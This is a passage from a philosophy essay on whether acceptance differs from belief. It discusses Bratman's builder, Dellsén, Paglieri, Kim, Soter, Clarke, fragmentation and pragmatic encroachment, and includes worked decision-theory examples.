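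Mark Kaplan defends the demand by separating belief from confidence. On his view, to believe something is roughly to be inclined to assert it when one's only aim is to assert the truth. He concludes that the historian should not say that her book contains a mistake, and his view commits him to saying that she should be prepared to believe it contains none. David Christensen replies that the historian may also believe that anyone who writes a faultless book will win a large prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car. On Kaplan's view, she should then be prepared to believe that she will soon be driving one. Clarke, in *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, denies that the historian's beliefs are inconsistent, and explains this with a theory on which what a person believes can vary with her situation. That solution would give up the context invariance of belief.

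Dellsén proposes that the demand applies to a kind of acceptance rather than to belief. Someone "noetically accepts" a claim if she has a policy of treating it as given whenever she explains a particular subject. The historian treats her 100 claims as given when she explains why people emigrated. The claims have to be consistent with one another, because an explanation built on contradictory claims must be wrong somewhere, and she has to be prepared to use whatever follows from them. She does not have to be confident that they are all true. Her admission in the preface doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns her book and her own fallibility and doesn't explain anything about emigration. The conclusion about the sports car doesn't follow either, because she doesn't use her beliefs about prizes to explain why so many early emigrants were Irish.

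Cohen cannot use this solution because he applies closure to acceptance in every context. Dellsén thinks this forces Cohen, like Kaplan, to say that the historian cannot rationally admit to a mistake.

Shaffer (2013), in *Epistemic paradox and the logic of acceptance*, seems to propose that belief may be closed under deduction while acceptance is not, which is the reverse of Dellsén's view. Suppose a person finds each statement in a paradox plausible and sees that together they imply a contradiction. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if her attitude were closed under deduction, she would be committed to every claim. Shaffer says that she merely accepts the statements, in a weak sense that carries no such commitment. He and Dellsén disagree about belief, but their claims about acceptance are compatible, because the historian is using the statements she accepts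 to build an account, while the person puzzling over a paradox is not trying to explain anything with them.

Dellsén does not extend his proposal to practical decisions. He directly disagrees with Bratman here, because he thinks that rational people should make those decisions with credences alone and treat only logical truths as given. He allows that other kinds of acceptance may be subject to the same demand, and Bratman's builder suggests that they sometimes are. If the builder accepts the top figure for each bill, he also has to accept their total, or choosing those figures was pointless.

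But closure can be dangerous in practice. Suppose a project manager has 100 suppliers, each with an independent 0.99 chance of delivering on time. She can sensibly take each on-time delivery for granted when she arranges the unloading. But if she therefore takes it for granted that all 100 will arrive on time, and signs a contract with a heavy penalty for any delay, she has accepted something that is probably false. She has more at stake than the historian, who with the same odds risks only having to correct a later edition.

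## Whether acceptance is a separate state of mind

If Dellsén is right that people should make practical decisions with credences alone, Bratman's builder does not need acceptance. He can decide by considering how likely each total is and how much it would hurt him. Paglieri reaches a similar conclusion without numbers. He asks whether acceptance is a basic state of mind, as belief is, or a compound of simpler ones, and argues that Bratman's examples contain only beliefs and goals.

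### Beliefs about what could happen

The builder thinks he can probably afford the whole project, but he believes the bills could exceed his budget and leave him in deep financial trouble. He wants to finish reasonably soon, but he wants even more to stay out of trouble. According to Paglieri, these beliefs and desires are enough to explain why he splits the project. If he thought the highest cost estimates were impossible, he would have no reason to split it, so his caution seems to depend on what he believes could happen.

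In Paglieri's everyday parallel, a sensible person in some parts of a large city may act as if any passer-by might snatch her bag, although she would not report any of them to the police. She need not accept that the man beside her is a thief. She is careful around everyone because she believes that somebody could rob her and she would hate that.

Paglieri explains the case of the accused friend by a change in the host's goals. The host can have the same beliefs about his friend's guilt at home and in the jury room. When he plans the dinner, he wants to be loyal and fair to someone who may be innocent. As a juror, he wants to reach the right conclusion about the charge. Paglieri suggests that the soldier believes despair would keep him from doing his duty and is determined to avoid that disgrace. A soldier who cared less about duty and was inclined to brood might reasonably plan nothing and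 lie low in a trench.

Philosophers on both sides already agree that beliefs and goals exist, so an explanation that uses only these is simpler than one that adds acceptance. Paglieri would allow "acceptance" as shorthand for a set of beliefs and goals that makes someone seem to act against one of her other beliefs. But he doubts that the shorthand is worth having, because nobody has said exactly which sets it covers.

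His explanation works well for the host, who can think "he may have done it, and I'm inviting him anyway" without ever using his friend's innocence as a premise. It works less well for the soldier, because a sense of duty explains why he plans his tour instead of hiding, but not whether he plans with the condition "if I am still alive". Bratman's claim is about which premises the soldier uses.

### Two builders with the same credences

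Decision theory makes the reduction more precise. The builder should split the project if

p × L > s

where p is his credence that the bills will exceed his 55,000, L is what running out of money would cost him, and s is the cost of splitting. He can apply this rule without taking any of the bills for granted.

Suppose again that every figure within each range is equally likely and that the three bills vary independently. The total exceeds 55,000 only if the bills fall short of their top figures by less than 3,000 altogether. In thousands, the carpenter's bill can fall short by up to 10, the plumber's by up to 6 and the electrician's by up to 4. The possible combinations therefore fill a box with a volume of 10 × 6 × 4 = 240. The combinations that break the budget fill one corner of the box, with a volume of 3³/6 = 4.5. The chance of running out is

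4.5/240 = 0.01875

or about 1.9 per cent. If running out would cost him 80,000, the expected loss from doing everything at once is 0.01875 × 80,000 = 1,500. He should split the project if splitting costs 1,000, but not if it costs 2,000.

A second builder has the same credences and possible losses but takes the top figures for granted. On that assumption, doing everything at once will leave him 3,000 short and cost him 80,000, so he splits the project whether splitting costs 1,000 or 2,000. While he keeps the assumption, he has reason to pay up to 80,000 to split, though he would probably reconsider planning on the top figures long before the price got that high. Once he reconsiders and does the sum, he decides as the first builder does.

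At a cost of 1,000, either explanation fits what both men do. At 2,000, they choose differently even though they have the same credences and face the same costs, so credences and costs alone cannot explain the second builder's choice. This doesn't make his choice a good one, since he pays 2,000 to avoid an expected loss of 1,500.

In practice, it would be hard to tell which kind of builder someone was. Suppose a builder who calculates carefully has a credence of 5 per cent that there is a shortage of workers. A shortage would raise the chance of running out to 15 per cent and the expected loss to 12,000, so his overall expected loss rises to 0.05 × 12,000 + 0.95 × 1,500 = 2,025. He would also split the project at 2,000. An observer would learn more by raising the price gradually, because this builder would stop splitting the project just above 2,025.

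The case does not refute Paglieri, because he puts no number on how much the builder wants to avoid trouble. He also suggests that the builder might simply believe that things go wrong, and so make it a policy to be prudent whenever a lot is at stake. Such a policy could lead the builder to split the project at both prices. But a policy he follows even when a fresh calculation would favour the other choice is close to what Bratman means by acceptance.

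Paglieri ends up defending a similar view. He proposes that accepting a proposition means having a conditional disposition to act on it only when one believes that certain circumstances hold. Someone who believes a proposition is ready to act on it whatever the circumstances. The builder is disposed to use the top figures when he risks bankruptcy, and he keeps this disposition while betting with his friend, when it has no effect. On this account, a reasonable person's acceptances stay the same across contexts, and only their effects change. Paglieri counts the disposition as a basic feature of the mind, a status he denied to acceptance as Bratman describes it.

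Paglieri challenges anyone to find an acceptance that is neither conditional in this way nor simply a belief. Alston's philosopher of free will seems to have one, but Paglieri would presumably count her attitude as belief, since he holds that anyone who endorses a proposition unconditionally believes it.

The second builder's behaviour could also come from an intention. He may intend to plan with the top figures while having ordinary beliefs about what the work will cost. Intentions are fairly stable in Bratman's planning theory, which would explain why the builder keeps to his figures when the price of splitting rises. Explaining his behaviour would then require an intention as well as beliefs and desires, but no further state. Bratman could reply that by "accepting" the figures he just means using them as the intention requires, and the remaining disagreement would be largely about words.

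### What people settle before they calculate

The first builder's calculation leaves out almost everything that could happen. His bank could fail, for example, or the house could burn down before the carpenter arrives. Kim (2012) argues in *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* that nobody could include it all. A complete description of the world would answer every question anyone could ask about it, and no human can grasp such a description, let alone say how likely it is. Kim compares the task to judging which of two sounds is more pleasant when both are too high to hear. More time and memory would not help. Leonard Savage, whose version of decision theory Kim discusses, himself thought it "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way.

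People calculate with small models of their situation. Kim's example is Carl, who has inherited enough money for a trip to the Maldives but not for an expedition to Everest. He can take the trip now or invest the money and hope to afford Everest later. At first he considers only whether the investment will succeed. Then he realises that bad weather could keep him from the summit even if he gets to Everest. If this possibility would change his choice, his first model was too simple. On Kim's account, a model is detailed enough when no further detail would change Carl's preferences. Carl cannot check every further detail, so at some point he has to judge that the rest are irrelevant, and this judgement does not come in degrees.

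Kim is replying to philosophers who would do without both outright belief and acceptance. Kim reports that Patrick Maher denied outright belief any role in rational action, and that Richard Jeffrey thought the notion was vague and that credences had made it outdated. If Kim is right, people must make some all-or-nothing judgements before they can start calculating with credences.

The argument gives less support to acceptance in Bratman's sense. Kim distinguishes judging something relevant from taking it for granted. Someone choosing a film may treat its length as relevant without assuming that it lasts two hours. The builder also believes that his bank will not fail, and this ordinary belief is enough to explain why he leaves out the possibility that it will. He needs acceptance only when he takes for granted something he doesn't believe.

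He may have to do that within the calculation itself. To arrive at 1.9 per cent, he treated every figure in each range as equally likely and the three bills as independent, and he has no particular reason to believe either assumption. Lennertz (2022) argues that people with imprecise credences who nevertheless settle on a precise number plausibly accept, in Bratman's sense, that the probability is that number. If so, the builder who calculates has also accepted something, though what he takes for granted is a probability of 1.9 per cent rather than the other builder's total of 58,000.

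A defender of credences can answer that the builder need not always settle on a number. He could calculate the expected loss twice, getting 1,500 if the bills are independent and 12,000 if they rise together. If splitting costs 1,000, he should split in either case. If it costs 2,000, he should split only if the bills rise together, so he has to settle on a number or choose in some other way.

*Belief and contextual acceptance* (Cresto 2010) takes a middle position. In its model, people can deliberately and rationally shift their credences to change what they accept in a context. If they do this often enough, their beliefs may change too, but only as a side effect. On a model like this, the builder might raise his credence in high bills while planning. Acceptance can then be explained by credences alone, but the builder no longer has a single set of credences, fixed by his evidence, that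 guides everything he does.

Kim also offers a rule for when a person may take a proposition for granted, an act Kim calls "premising". The person must think the proposition more likely than not, and assuming it must leave her preferences among her options unchanged. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that a coin will land heads, and she can have either $10 for certain or a bet that pays nothing on heads and $200 on tails. She prefers the bet because its expected value is $20. If she took heads for granted, the bet would look worthless and she would prefer the $10, so she may not do so. If the bet paid only $10 on tails, its expected value would be $1. She would then prefer the certain $10 with or without the assumption, so she could take heads for granted.

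A person who follows this rule uses fixed premises only as a shortcut, and they never change what she chooses. The rule forbids the second builder's assumption even when splitting costs 1,000, because he gives it a credence of less than 2 per cent. That seems too strict, since at that price the assumption leads him to the right decision and saves him a calculation. The rule's other condition is hard to use, because a person may have to do the calculation she was hoping to avoid to find out whether an assumption would leave her preferences unchanged.

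It therefore makes good sense for people with limited time to reason from fixed premises, sometimes including ones they do not believe. But we can infer little from this about how they keep a premise fixed. The builder could do it with an intention, a habit or a state of mind quite different from both, and would save the same amount of time.

### Blocking the effects of a belief

On Soter's Gating View, accepting something blocks a belief's usual effects. The person has to watch for places where the belief would influence her and redirect her thinking there. If she accepts that a habitually late friend will be on time for lunch, she might arrive a few minutes early, make no other plans and stop herself from thinking about the last few times he was late. A father who accepts his daughter's word about something serious, while believing that she is lying, has a much harder task, because they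 live together and the belief could affect what he notices, what he plans and how far he trusts her with anything else.

Someone who believes that Joe stole some money can redirect her thinking in several ways. She can block that belief and treat the identity of the thief as an open question, or she can go further and reason as if Amy took the money. Soter thinks both involve the same mechanism, as does some of what other philosophers call suspending judgement. If she is right, the mechanism is not unique to acceptance.

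Soter distinguishes acceptance from supposition by how much effort each takes. She can easily suppose that a crowd of angry elephants is outside her apartment and work out what would follow. To accept it, she would have to override many beliefs about her street and act accordingly, perhaps by staying indoors all day. She thinks this would be implausibly difficult.

Her account also suggests how a believer might differ from someone who accepts the same proposition with complete success. Both could draw the same inferences and do the same things, but only the accepter would have to work at it. When tired or distracted, the accepter should start to slip back into relying on what she really believes. Paglieri's explanation in terms of beliefs and goals gives no particular reason to expect such slips.

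Soter draws her evidence from research on how people control their emotions, mainly from work on expressive suppression, in which people hide the outward signs of an emotion they already feel. James Gross and Robert Levenson (1993) showed 85 people a short, disgusting film. They asked some to just watch it and others to behave so that an observer would not know they were feeling anything. The second group showed less emotion but reported feeling as much as the first. Soter needs this result because, on her account, accepting a proposition changes what a belief does but leaves the belief in place.

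Other experiments concern the effort of hiding feelings. Jane Richards and Gross (2000) found that people who did this during a film later remembered fewer of its details. In a second experiment, they used slides to compare this suppression with reappraisal, which means thinking about something upsetting in a way that makes it less so. Only suppression worsened people's memory of the slides. Soter also cites work by Emilie Franchow and Yana Suchy linking suppression in daily life to poorer general cognitive performance. She takes such findings to show that blocking the effects of a mental state uses up limited mental resources.

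But the people in these experiments were hiding disgust or distress, not trying to stop relying on a belief. A person can feel her facial expression and correct it, but she may not notice that a confession she is trying to disregard has made another witness seem more credible. Soter acknowledges that researchers have paid less attention to suppressing emotion's effects on thought, and that suppression alone may be especially ineffective there. Since beliefs mainly affect reasoning, her proposal most needs evidence about suppressing effects on thought, which is the evidence that is scarcest.

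Mock jurors would be better subjects. An experimenter could let them hear a confession, have a judge exclude it, and ask half of them to keep a long number in mind while they reach a verdict. If bracketing takes the kind of effort Soter describes, the jurors remembering the number should convict more often. The experimenter would also need a group who heard no confession, to check whether remembering a number makes people readier to convict in general.

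Even a clear result would not prove that acceptance is a separate state. The juror in Soter's account has a belief, a reason not to rely on it and some capacity for self-control, and Paglieri could grant all three without adding a new state of mind. Soter's later work can support this reading. Soter (2024) argues in *A defense of back‐end doxastic voluntarism* that philosophers who ask whether people can control their beliefs have largely ignored control over how beliefs guide people. If accepting is a way of exercising that control, it is something people do with their beliefs and need not be a second state.

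The account is harder to apply to the builder. He expects lower bills than he plans for, but he does not have to keep resisting that belief while he plans. He writes the higher figure, 58,000, on a sheet of paper and subtracts it from what he has. If he is interrupted, he can look at the sheet and carry on.

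## Does belief stay the same across contexts?

When the builder goes out to dinner, he stops relying on his cautious total, but he still expects to pay less than that, as he did all afternoon. The test for context invariance depends on acceptance changing between contexts while belief stays the same, so it fails if beliefs also change between contexts.

In Paglieri's paraphrase, Bratman claims that people do not typically think it reasonable to believe a proposition relative to one context but not relative to another. People can still change their minds when they learn something. But on Bratman's view, a person with the same evidence and at the same time cannot reasonably believe that a pharmacy is open when planning a shopping trip and not believe it when advising a sister who needs cough medicine.

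### The case for invariance

Soter imagines someone who believes on Tuesdays, but not on Thursdays, that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. She says this would be irrational and psychologically very odd. The day of the week has nothing to do with where Mercury is. If this person knew about his habit, he would have to think on Tuesday that by Thursday he would have stopped believing something true for no reason. The lawyer, by contrast, does not think she makes a mistake when she stops taking her client's innocence for granted at brunch.

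People also need to combine beliefs from different parts of their lives. Suppose a nurse learns on the ward that grapefruit juice is dangerous with a certain heart drug. On Saturday, while shopping for her father, who takes the drug, she puts the juice back on the shelf. If she believed the fact about the juice only relative to the ward, she could not combine it with what she knows about her father's pills. She also could not have listed in advance every setting in which the fact might matter.

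Plans raise a similar problem. Bratman requires a person's plans to be consistent with her beliefs, and people often make a plan in one setting and carry it out in another. If the nurse's belief that the trains run on Sundays held only relative to work, it would be unclear whether her plan to visit her father by train on Sunday was consistent with her beliefs.

People keep using their ordinary beliefs even while pretending. Neil Van Leeuwen, who applies the context test to religious conviction, points out in Philosophy Talk's *Theological Correctness Part II* that actors still use factual beliefs to keep track of their surroundings. For example, an actor playing a blind king avoids the orchestra pit because he still believes it is there.

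These arguments are weaker than they look. The Mercury example shows that belief should not vary with something arbitrary like the day of the week, but other features of a context may be less arbitrary. The nurse needs to be able to use her belief in the supermarket, but that doesn't mean she will always think of it there.

### Clarke and the gull in the garden

In *Assertion, Belief, and Context*, Clarke argues that a person can stop believing something without changing her mind. On his view, the same state of mind can be a belief in one context but not in another, depending on which alternatives the person takes seriously.

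In one of Clarke's examples, Amanda sees a large gull in a garden. She can tell a lesser black-backed gull from a great black-backed gull only by its legs, which she can't see. Because the garden is some way inland, she does not consider the great black-backed gull, and she believes that the bird is a lesser black-backed gull. Clarke says that she would suspend judgement nearer the sea. But distance from the sea is evidence about which gull it is, so a better version of the example keeps Amanda in the same garden and has a neighbour ask whether the bird might be a great black-backed gull. Suppose she realises that she cannot rule this out.

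Clarke represents a context as the set of possibilities that a person takes seriously, and he ranks possibilities by how strongly she is disposed to rule them out. She believes whatever is true in all of the context's possibilities that she is least disposed to rule out. Amanda is equally disposed to rule out that the bird is a lesser black-backed gull (L) and that it is a great black-backed gull (G), and she is more strongly disposed to rule out that it is a herring gull (H).

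| | Possibilities she takes seriously | Possibilities she does not rule out | What she believes about the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | L, H | L | It is a lesser black-backed gull |
| After the question | L, G, H | L, G | It is a black-backed gull, lesser or great |

The ranking is the same in both rows. Amanda was disposed all along to leave both L and G open if both came up, and the neighbour's question brought up G. Higher stakes might have done the same. Although L and G are tied, she may think G much less likely than L and still be unwilling to rule it out.

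Clarke uses the model to explain why sceptical arguments work on some people. A philosophy student who hears that she might be a brain in a vat, stimulated to have all her usual experiences, may find she can't rule this out and so stop believing she has hands. Clarke suspects that his grandmother would keep believing she has hands, because it would be very hard to make her take that possibility seriously. So even on his view, some beliefs stay the same in almost every context.

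Clarke's main argument starts from the common view that an assertion is sincere if and only if the speaker believes what she asserts. Suppose Amanda says "It's a black-backed gull" to friends who have ruled out the great black-backed kind. She intends them to conclude that it is a lesser black-backed gull, and Clarke thinks she is sincere only if she believes this herself. If her friends were considering both kinds, she would intend them to conclude only that it is one of the two, and would need to believe only that. Yet she asserts the same thing in both conversations. Clarke concludes that what it takes to believe that the bird is a black-backed gull differs between the two conversations.

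A defender of Bratman can reply that Amanda faces two separate demands. In both conversations she must believe that the bird is a black-backed gull, or her assertion is insincere. In the conversation where her friends have ruled out a great black-backed gull, she must also believe that they are right, or she misleads them. Suppose she had secretly seen the legs and knew that it was a great black-backed gull. Her friends might later call her sly, but they would not deny that she believed what she said. Clarke needs sincerity to cover everything that a speaker intends to convey, and in that sense it is much less obvious that believing what one asserts is enough for sincerity.

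Clarke's *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* treats outright belief as a credence of 1 and allows credences to vary with context. On this theory, Amanda is certain that the bird is a lesser black-backed gull until her neighbour speaks. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* rejects this approach. Offering Amanda a bet would not easily settle whether she is certain, because the offer might make her think of the other kind of gull. Julia Staffel, in an exchange with Clarke published as *Are Credences Different From Beliefs?* (2024), argues that philosophers need to distinguish mental states from the models that represent them. A model that gives Amanda a credence of 1 may represent only that she is ignoring an alternative, not that she feels certain.

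Clarke's view is also closer to Bratman's than it first appears, because Amanda's ranking does not change. Kim similarly distinguishes the beliefs people construct for a particular decision from their stable background attitudes. If either is right, an observer who compares what Amanda believes at two moments should also ask what she would leave open if the same possibilities came up both times.

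### Beliefs that do not come to mind

On Monday a man tells a colleague that the tunnel on his way to work is closed for a month. On Tuesday he drives towards the tunnel as usual and has to turn round. He has heard nothing overnight to suggest that it reopened, and he has not decided to take for granted that it is open.

Some philosophers would explain this by fragmentation, the view that a mind holds separate bodies of belief and that different situations call up different ones. Soter lists Andy Egan, Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum as recent defenders of fragmentation who reject the idea that belief is the same in every context. On this kind of view, the man uses a body of belief that includes the closure when he talks about the roads, and an older one in which the tunnel is open when he drives.

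Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, argue that to account for someone's behaviour, we must specify both what information she has and the conditions under which she can access it. They mention a bank manager who turns the dials of a safe in the right way to open it. Suppose she can do this with her hands on the dials but can't tell a colleague the numbers over the phone. If we said only that she has the combination, or that she lacks it, we would leave out this difference.

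The abstract of *Fragmentation and Information Access* proposes representing such a mind with an "access table", which pairs each purpose with the information available for it. The manager's table would list the combination beside "opening the safe" but not beside "answering the phone". The abstract also describes people who can't answer a puzzle question even though the answer is a word they know. For example, someone who uses "dreamt" every week may be unable to think of an English word ending in "mt".

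In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy surveys a wide range of data and concludes that beliefs about ordinary matters of fact can also guide people in some contexts and not in others, so the pattern extends beyond obscure words and habitual journeys.

Even a reasonable person's beliefs may differ between contexts, so it is not enough for Bratman to answer that his claim is about reasonable belief and that the driver was careless. Rayo and Elga, in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop a decision theory in which one state of mind contains several sets of credences, each tied to a different condition of choice. On their theory, a rational person can be fragmented, because rationality does not require ordinary people to see everything that follows logically from what they know. It does require them to think often in ways that make their minds more unified. Bratman may therefore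 have to give up the claim that a reasonable person's beliefs are already the same in every context. He can still make the weaker claim that she has reason to bring them together when she notices that they differ.

Fragmentation may not fully explain such cases. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes it from another account of why people have limited access to their information. Wolfgang Schwarz considers a chess player who knows the rules and can see the board but does not realise that his move allows an easy checkmate. Schwarz thinks models with separate fragments are promising for such cases but still a crude simplification. The context test does not require choosing between these theories, because on all of them the player has trouble using what he already knows.

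### Asking why the attitude varies

If belief can vary in these ways, an observer who sees an attitude change between contexts cannot conclude that it is acceptance. An attitude that stays the same isn't necessarily a belief either, as the example of the instructor who treats every gun as loaded shows. The test can still be useful if the observer finds out why the attitude changes.

The driver's belief varies with cues, whereas the lawyer's acceptance varies with her reasons in each context. If the driver hears about the closure on the radio, he will take the other road, but he would not start believing that the tunnel was open just because this would be convenient for his employer. The lawyer needs no reminder of the evidence against her client, because she has the file on her desk. She stops relying on his innocence when the premise would no longer help him, as with the plea offer.

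Soter does not think that defenders of fragmentation take the variation in belief to be voluntary. The driver did not choose to forget, and once he notices what he has done, he will regard it as a lapse and might stick a note on the dashboard. The lawyer, by contrast, can know exactly how her attitude varies and see nothing to correct.

Clarke's model seems to imply that the lawyer believes her client is innocent while she is at work, if her working context includes only possibilities in which somebody else took the money. Clarke allows that people sometimes choose to ignore genuine possibilities because it helps them reason. But the lawyer and Amanda would respond differently if someone raised a possibility they had ignored. When the neighbour mentions the great black-backed gull, Amanda stops believing that the bird is a lesser black-backed gull. If a colleague says that the client might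 be guilty, the lawyer can take the possibility seriously and still keep her premise as she looks for other suspects.

The results will not always be this clear. After thirty years of defending people, a barrister may no longer decide to set her client's guilt aside, because she stops thinking about it when she walks into court. Her attitude then depends on a cue, as the driver's does. To test it, an observer could mention the evidence of guilt during a break in the trial. If she keeps to her premise and can explain its purpose, she accepts it, however automatic it has become. If the reminder confuses her and she starts to reason from his guilt, she may only have been forgetting the evidence. One reminder would not be conclusive, because she might just be tired.

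### What can look like a change of attitude

When someone relies on a claim in the morning but not in the afternoon, the most obvious explanation other than the change of context is that she learned something in between. One way to check is to return her to the first context and see whether she relies on the claim again. For example, a lawyer might set a premise aside at noon to deal with a plea offer, then go back to it at two o'clock. She would have less reason to go back to it if she had abandoned it because of something she learned at noon.

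A context can also provide evidence. Amanda might infer from the neighbour's question that he has seen the bird's legs. To rule this out, an experimenter could have her draw the names of gulls from a hat and consider each in turn, so she has no reason to think anyone knows more than she does. More generally, people should have the same relevant information in both contexts.

A person who seems to change their answer between contexts may have answered two different questions. In another of Clarke's examples, Moe has to pay in a cheque before Monday and asks Curly whether the bank will be open tomorrow, a Saturday. Curly was there on a Saturday two weeks ago, so he says that it is open on Saturdays. Moe already knew that, and is worried that the bank has changed its hours since. If Moe then asked about that, Curly might say that he had no idea, and it would look as if he had taken back his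 answer, when he had only told Moe the usual hours. An experimenter can avoid the confusion by asking in both contexts, in the same words, whether the bank will open its doors this Saturday. Both contexts need the full wording because, on Clarke's view, a more detailed question can introduce new alternatives.

An experimenter can check for a failure to recall by giving people the same reminder and enough time to think in each context. If the driver had failed to recall the closure, he would then say in both the office and the car that the tunnel is closed. Reminding him only in the car would add another difference between the contexts.

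What people say may not express their attitude. The lawyer can tell the jury that her client is innocent whether she believes it, takes it for granted or is just making the best speech she can. Her private work, such as the leads she pays an investigator to follow, is better evidence of what she accepts. A friend could ask her in confidence what she believes.

Paying people for correct answers also discourages them from saying what suits them, but it creates a new practical context. The builder's bet showed what he expected to pay, but the electrician's start date would have been better evidence of what the builder was taking for granted in his plans.

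## Do belief and acceptance respond to the stakes?

In one of Bratman's examples, he thinks a chair and a two-storey ladder are equally likely to be sound, but he takes only the chair's soundness for granted. He sits on the chair without checking it, but checks the ladder before he climbs it, because a fall from the ladder would be much worse.

Some invented numbers show why this is sensible. Suppose he has a credence of 0.999 that the chair is sound and the same credence that the ladder is. An inspection costs him 1 in time and trouble, and would reveal any fault. He should inspect when

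(1 − c) × L > 1

where c is his credence that the thing is sound and L is what he would lose if it gave way. If the chair collapsed, he would lose 10, so the left-hand side is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 and he should just sit down. If the ladder collapsed, he would lose 5,000. This gives 0.001 × 5,000 = 5, so he should inspect the ladder.

He can skip the inspection if his credence is at least 1 − 1/L, which is 0.9 for the chair and 0.9998 for the ladder. His credence of 0.999 is well above the threshold for the chair but slightly below the one for the ladder, so he can skip only the chair's inspection.

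The rule determines what he should do, but not whether he still believes the ladder is sound as he walks up to it. On Bratman's account, only what he takes for granted has to change. His belief can stay the same, as the builder's did when he turned from his plans to the bet.

### Belief with a moving threshold

Some philosophers think that high stakes can make a person lose the belief itself. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, attribute such a view to Brian Weatherson, Dorit Ganson and, on a natural reading, Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. On this view, believing a proposition is having a high enough credence in it, and the threshold depends on the person's practical situation.

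The view grew out of a debate about knowledge. In Ross and Schroeder's version of the standard cases, Hannah makes an almond butter sandwich, a peanut butter sandwich and a tuna sandwich. The first two look alike, but Hannah tells Sarah that the almond butter one is on the right. In one case, a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, and Sarah points to the sandwich on the right and says it is almond butter. Most people would say that she knows this. In the other case, her visitor is a nephew with a severe peanut allergy, who would like almond butter slightly better than tuna. Sarah gives him the tuna sandwich, which she can recognise by sight. Now it seems natural to say that she does not know which of the other two is almond butter, although Hannah told her the same thing in both cases.

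One explanation is that people who know something can rationally act on it. Sarah cannot rationally act on Hannah's word when a mistake would kill her nephew, so she does not know. But it would be strange if the allergy made it less likely that Hannah had put the sandwiches where she said. The moving threshold avoids this result. Sarah's evidence justifies the same credence in both cases, but when her nephew is in the kitchen, that credence is too low to count as belief, so she lacks the belief that knowledge requires.

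Ganson suggests that believing something outright means being willing to act as if it were true "in all or most circumstances", and that we do not count as believing it in circumstances where our credence is too low for this. Weatherson's 2005 account used a more exact test. Roughly, a person believes a proposition if assuming it would not change her preferences among the options that matter to her. For the chair and the ladder, the expected values are:

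| | Use it at once | Inspect it first |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | −0.01 | −1 |
| Chair, assuming it is sound | 0 | −1 |
| Ladder | −5 | −1 |
| Ladder, assuming it is sound | 0 | −1 |

Bratman would rather sit down at once whether or not he assumes that the chair is sound, so he passes the test for believing that it is. With the ladder, assuming that it is sound reverses his preference, so he fails the test. If he decides to leave the gutters for another day, he no longer faces that choice and can again believe that the ladder is sound.

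Kim's rule for taking a proposition for granted uses almost the same test as Weatherson's 2005 account of belief. Suppose a woman is 99 per cent confident of something. She can choose a risky bet that pays $1,000 if it is true but loses money if it is false, or a safer one that pays $100 if it is true and $1 if it is false. If the risky bet would lose her more than $89,099, she should choose the safer one, so she may not take the proposition for granted. Kim points out that a bad enough consequence can stop someone from taking any proposition for granted, however likely it is. Weatherson used the calculation to say what a person believes, while Kim uses it to say what a person may use as a premise, and the calculation alone does not show which of them is right.

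An example from Robert Nozick, quoted by Clarke, makes it more plausible that belief is what changes. Nozick believes that his new junior colleague is not a child molester, and would without hesitation list him among the people in the building who are not. Then he needs someone to look after his young child for two weeks, and for the first time he considers the probability that the colleague is one. He insists that he did believe in the colleague's innocence before. Nozick calls his suggestion that the belief holds only in some types of context "(very) tentative". A reader could also say that he believes in his colleague's innocence throughout but won't rely on that belief when choosing someone to look after his child.

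The threshold can also move without any added danger. Suppose a furniture restorer offers to check the chair for 0.005. The expected loss from sitting down without the check is 0.01, so Bratman should accept the offer. But if he assumed the chair was sound, he would refuse, so on the 2005 test he no longer believes it is sound. He hasn't learned anything about the chair, and a fall from it would hurt no more than before. It seems odd that he could lose a belief because someone offered him a cheap check, though someone who holds the view could reply that turning it down amounts to betting on the chair at very long odds.

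### Weatherson's later account

Weatherson (2024), in *Knowledge*, says he was wrong to infer what people believe from their choices, and should have looked at what they put into their deliberation. His example is two Boston Red Sox fans who are each offered a choice between two free bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win baseball's World Series this year, and the other pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year. Sully knows that the Red Sox won in 2004, so he sees at once that the $60 bet must be better and takes it. Mack wonders whether they won in 2005 instead, decides that 2004 is very likely, and also takes the $60 bet. Their choices are the same, even though only Sully took the date as given.

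On Weatherson's new account, a believer must be disposed to take the proposition as given in at least one possible decision. She must also be disposed to answer any question that currently interests her as she would if told to assume the proposition. Weatherson's character Erwin readily says that six full centuries have passed since the Battle of Agincourt, and he would give the same answer if the question began "If the Battle of Agincourt was in 1415". But when offered a bet on the date with the welfare of all humanity at stake, he declines, although he would accept if he could assume that 1415 was right. Weatherson concludes that Erwin does not believe the date while he is declining the bet.

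The account also implies that Bratman does not believe the ladder is sound while he is wondering whether to inspect it, because he would answer that question differently if he could assume it was sound. If a neighbour asks that evening how many usable ladders there are in the street, he can count this one without hesitation, so on this view he then believes it is sound.

The 2005 test assumed that people choose rationally, so it did not account for people who ignore the stakes. Weatherson later describes such a person, Stubbie, who uses the same street directory for driving and for hiking, although he knows that it shows few walking trails and almost nothing about the terrain. Stubbie is just as stubborn about his beliefs, and goes on taking ordinary knowledge for granted when a great deal depends on it. Weatherson thinks that Stubbie really has these beliefs and is irrational to keep them.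 If so, raising the stakes does not automatically remove a belief. A man like Stubbie would climb the ladder without checking it and still believe that it was sound.

Even when a belief does disappear, the stakes may only have caused the change. Suppose the sight of a $50,000 prize shocks Stubbie into reconsidering the date of Agincourt. Weatherson says the stakes caused Stubbie to change his mind, but his belief did not depend on them in any deeper sense. For most people, Weatherson thinks, the change of interests itself constitutes the change of belief. They can easily change back, an observer can predict when they will change, and they feel no shock. He admits that he is much less confident of this than of most of what he says in the book. The climber who calmly inspects his ladder and then counts it as usable that evening fits Weatherson's description, but he would fit it equally well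 if he had kept the belief and stopped using it for a few minutes.

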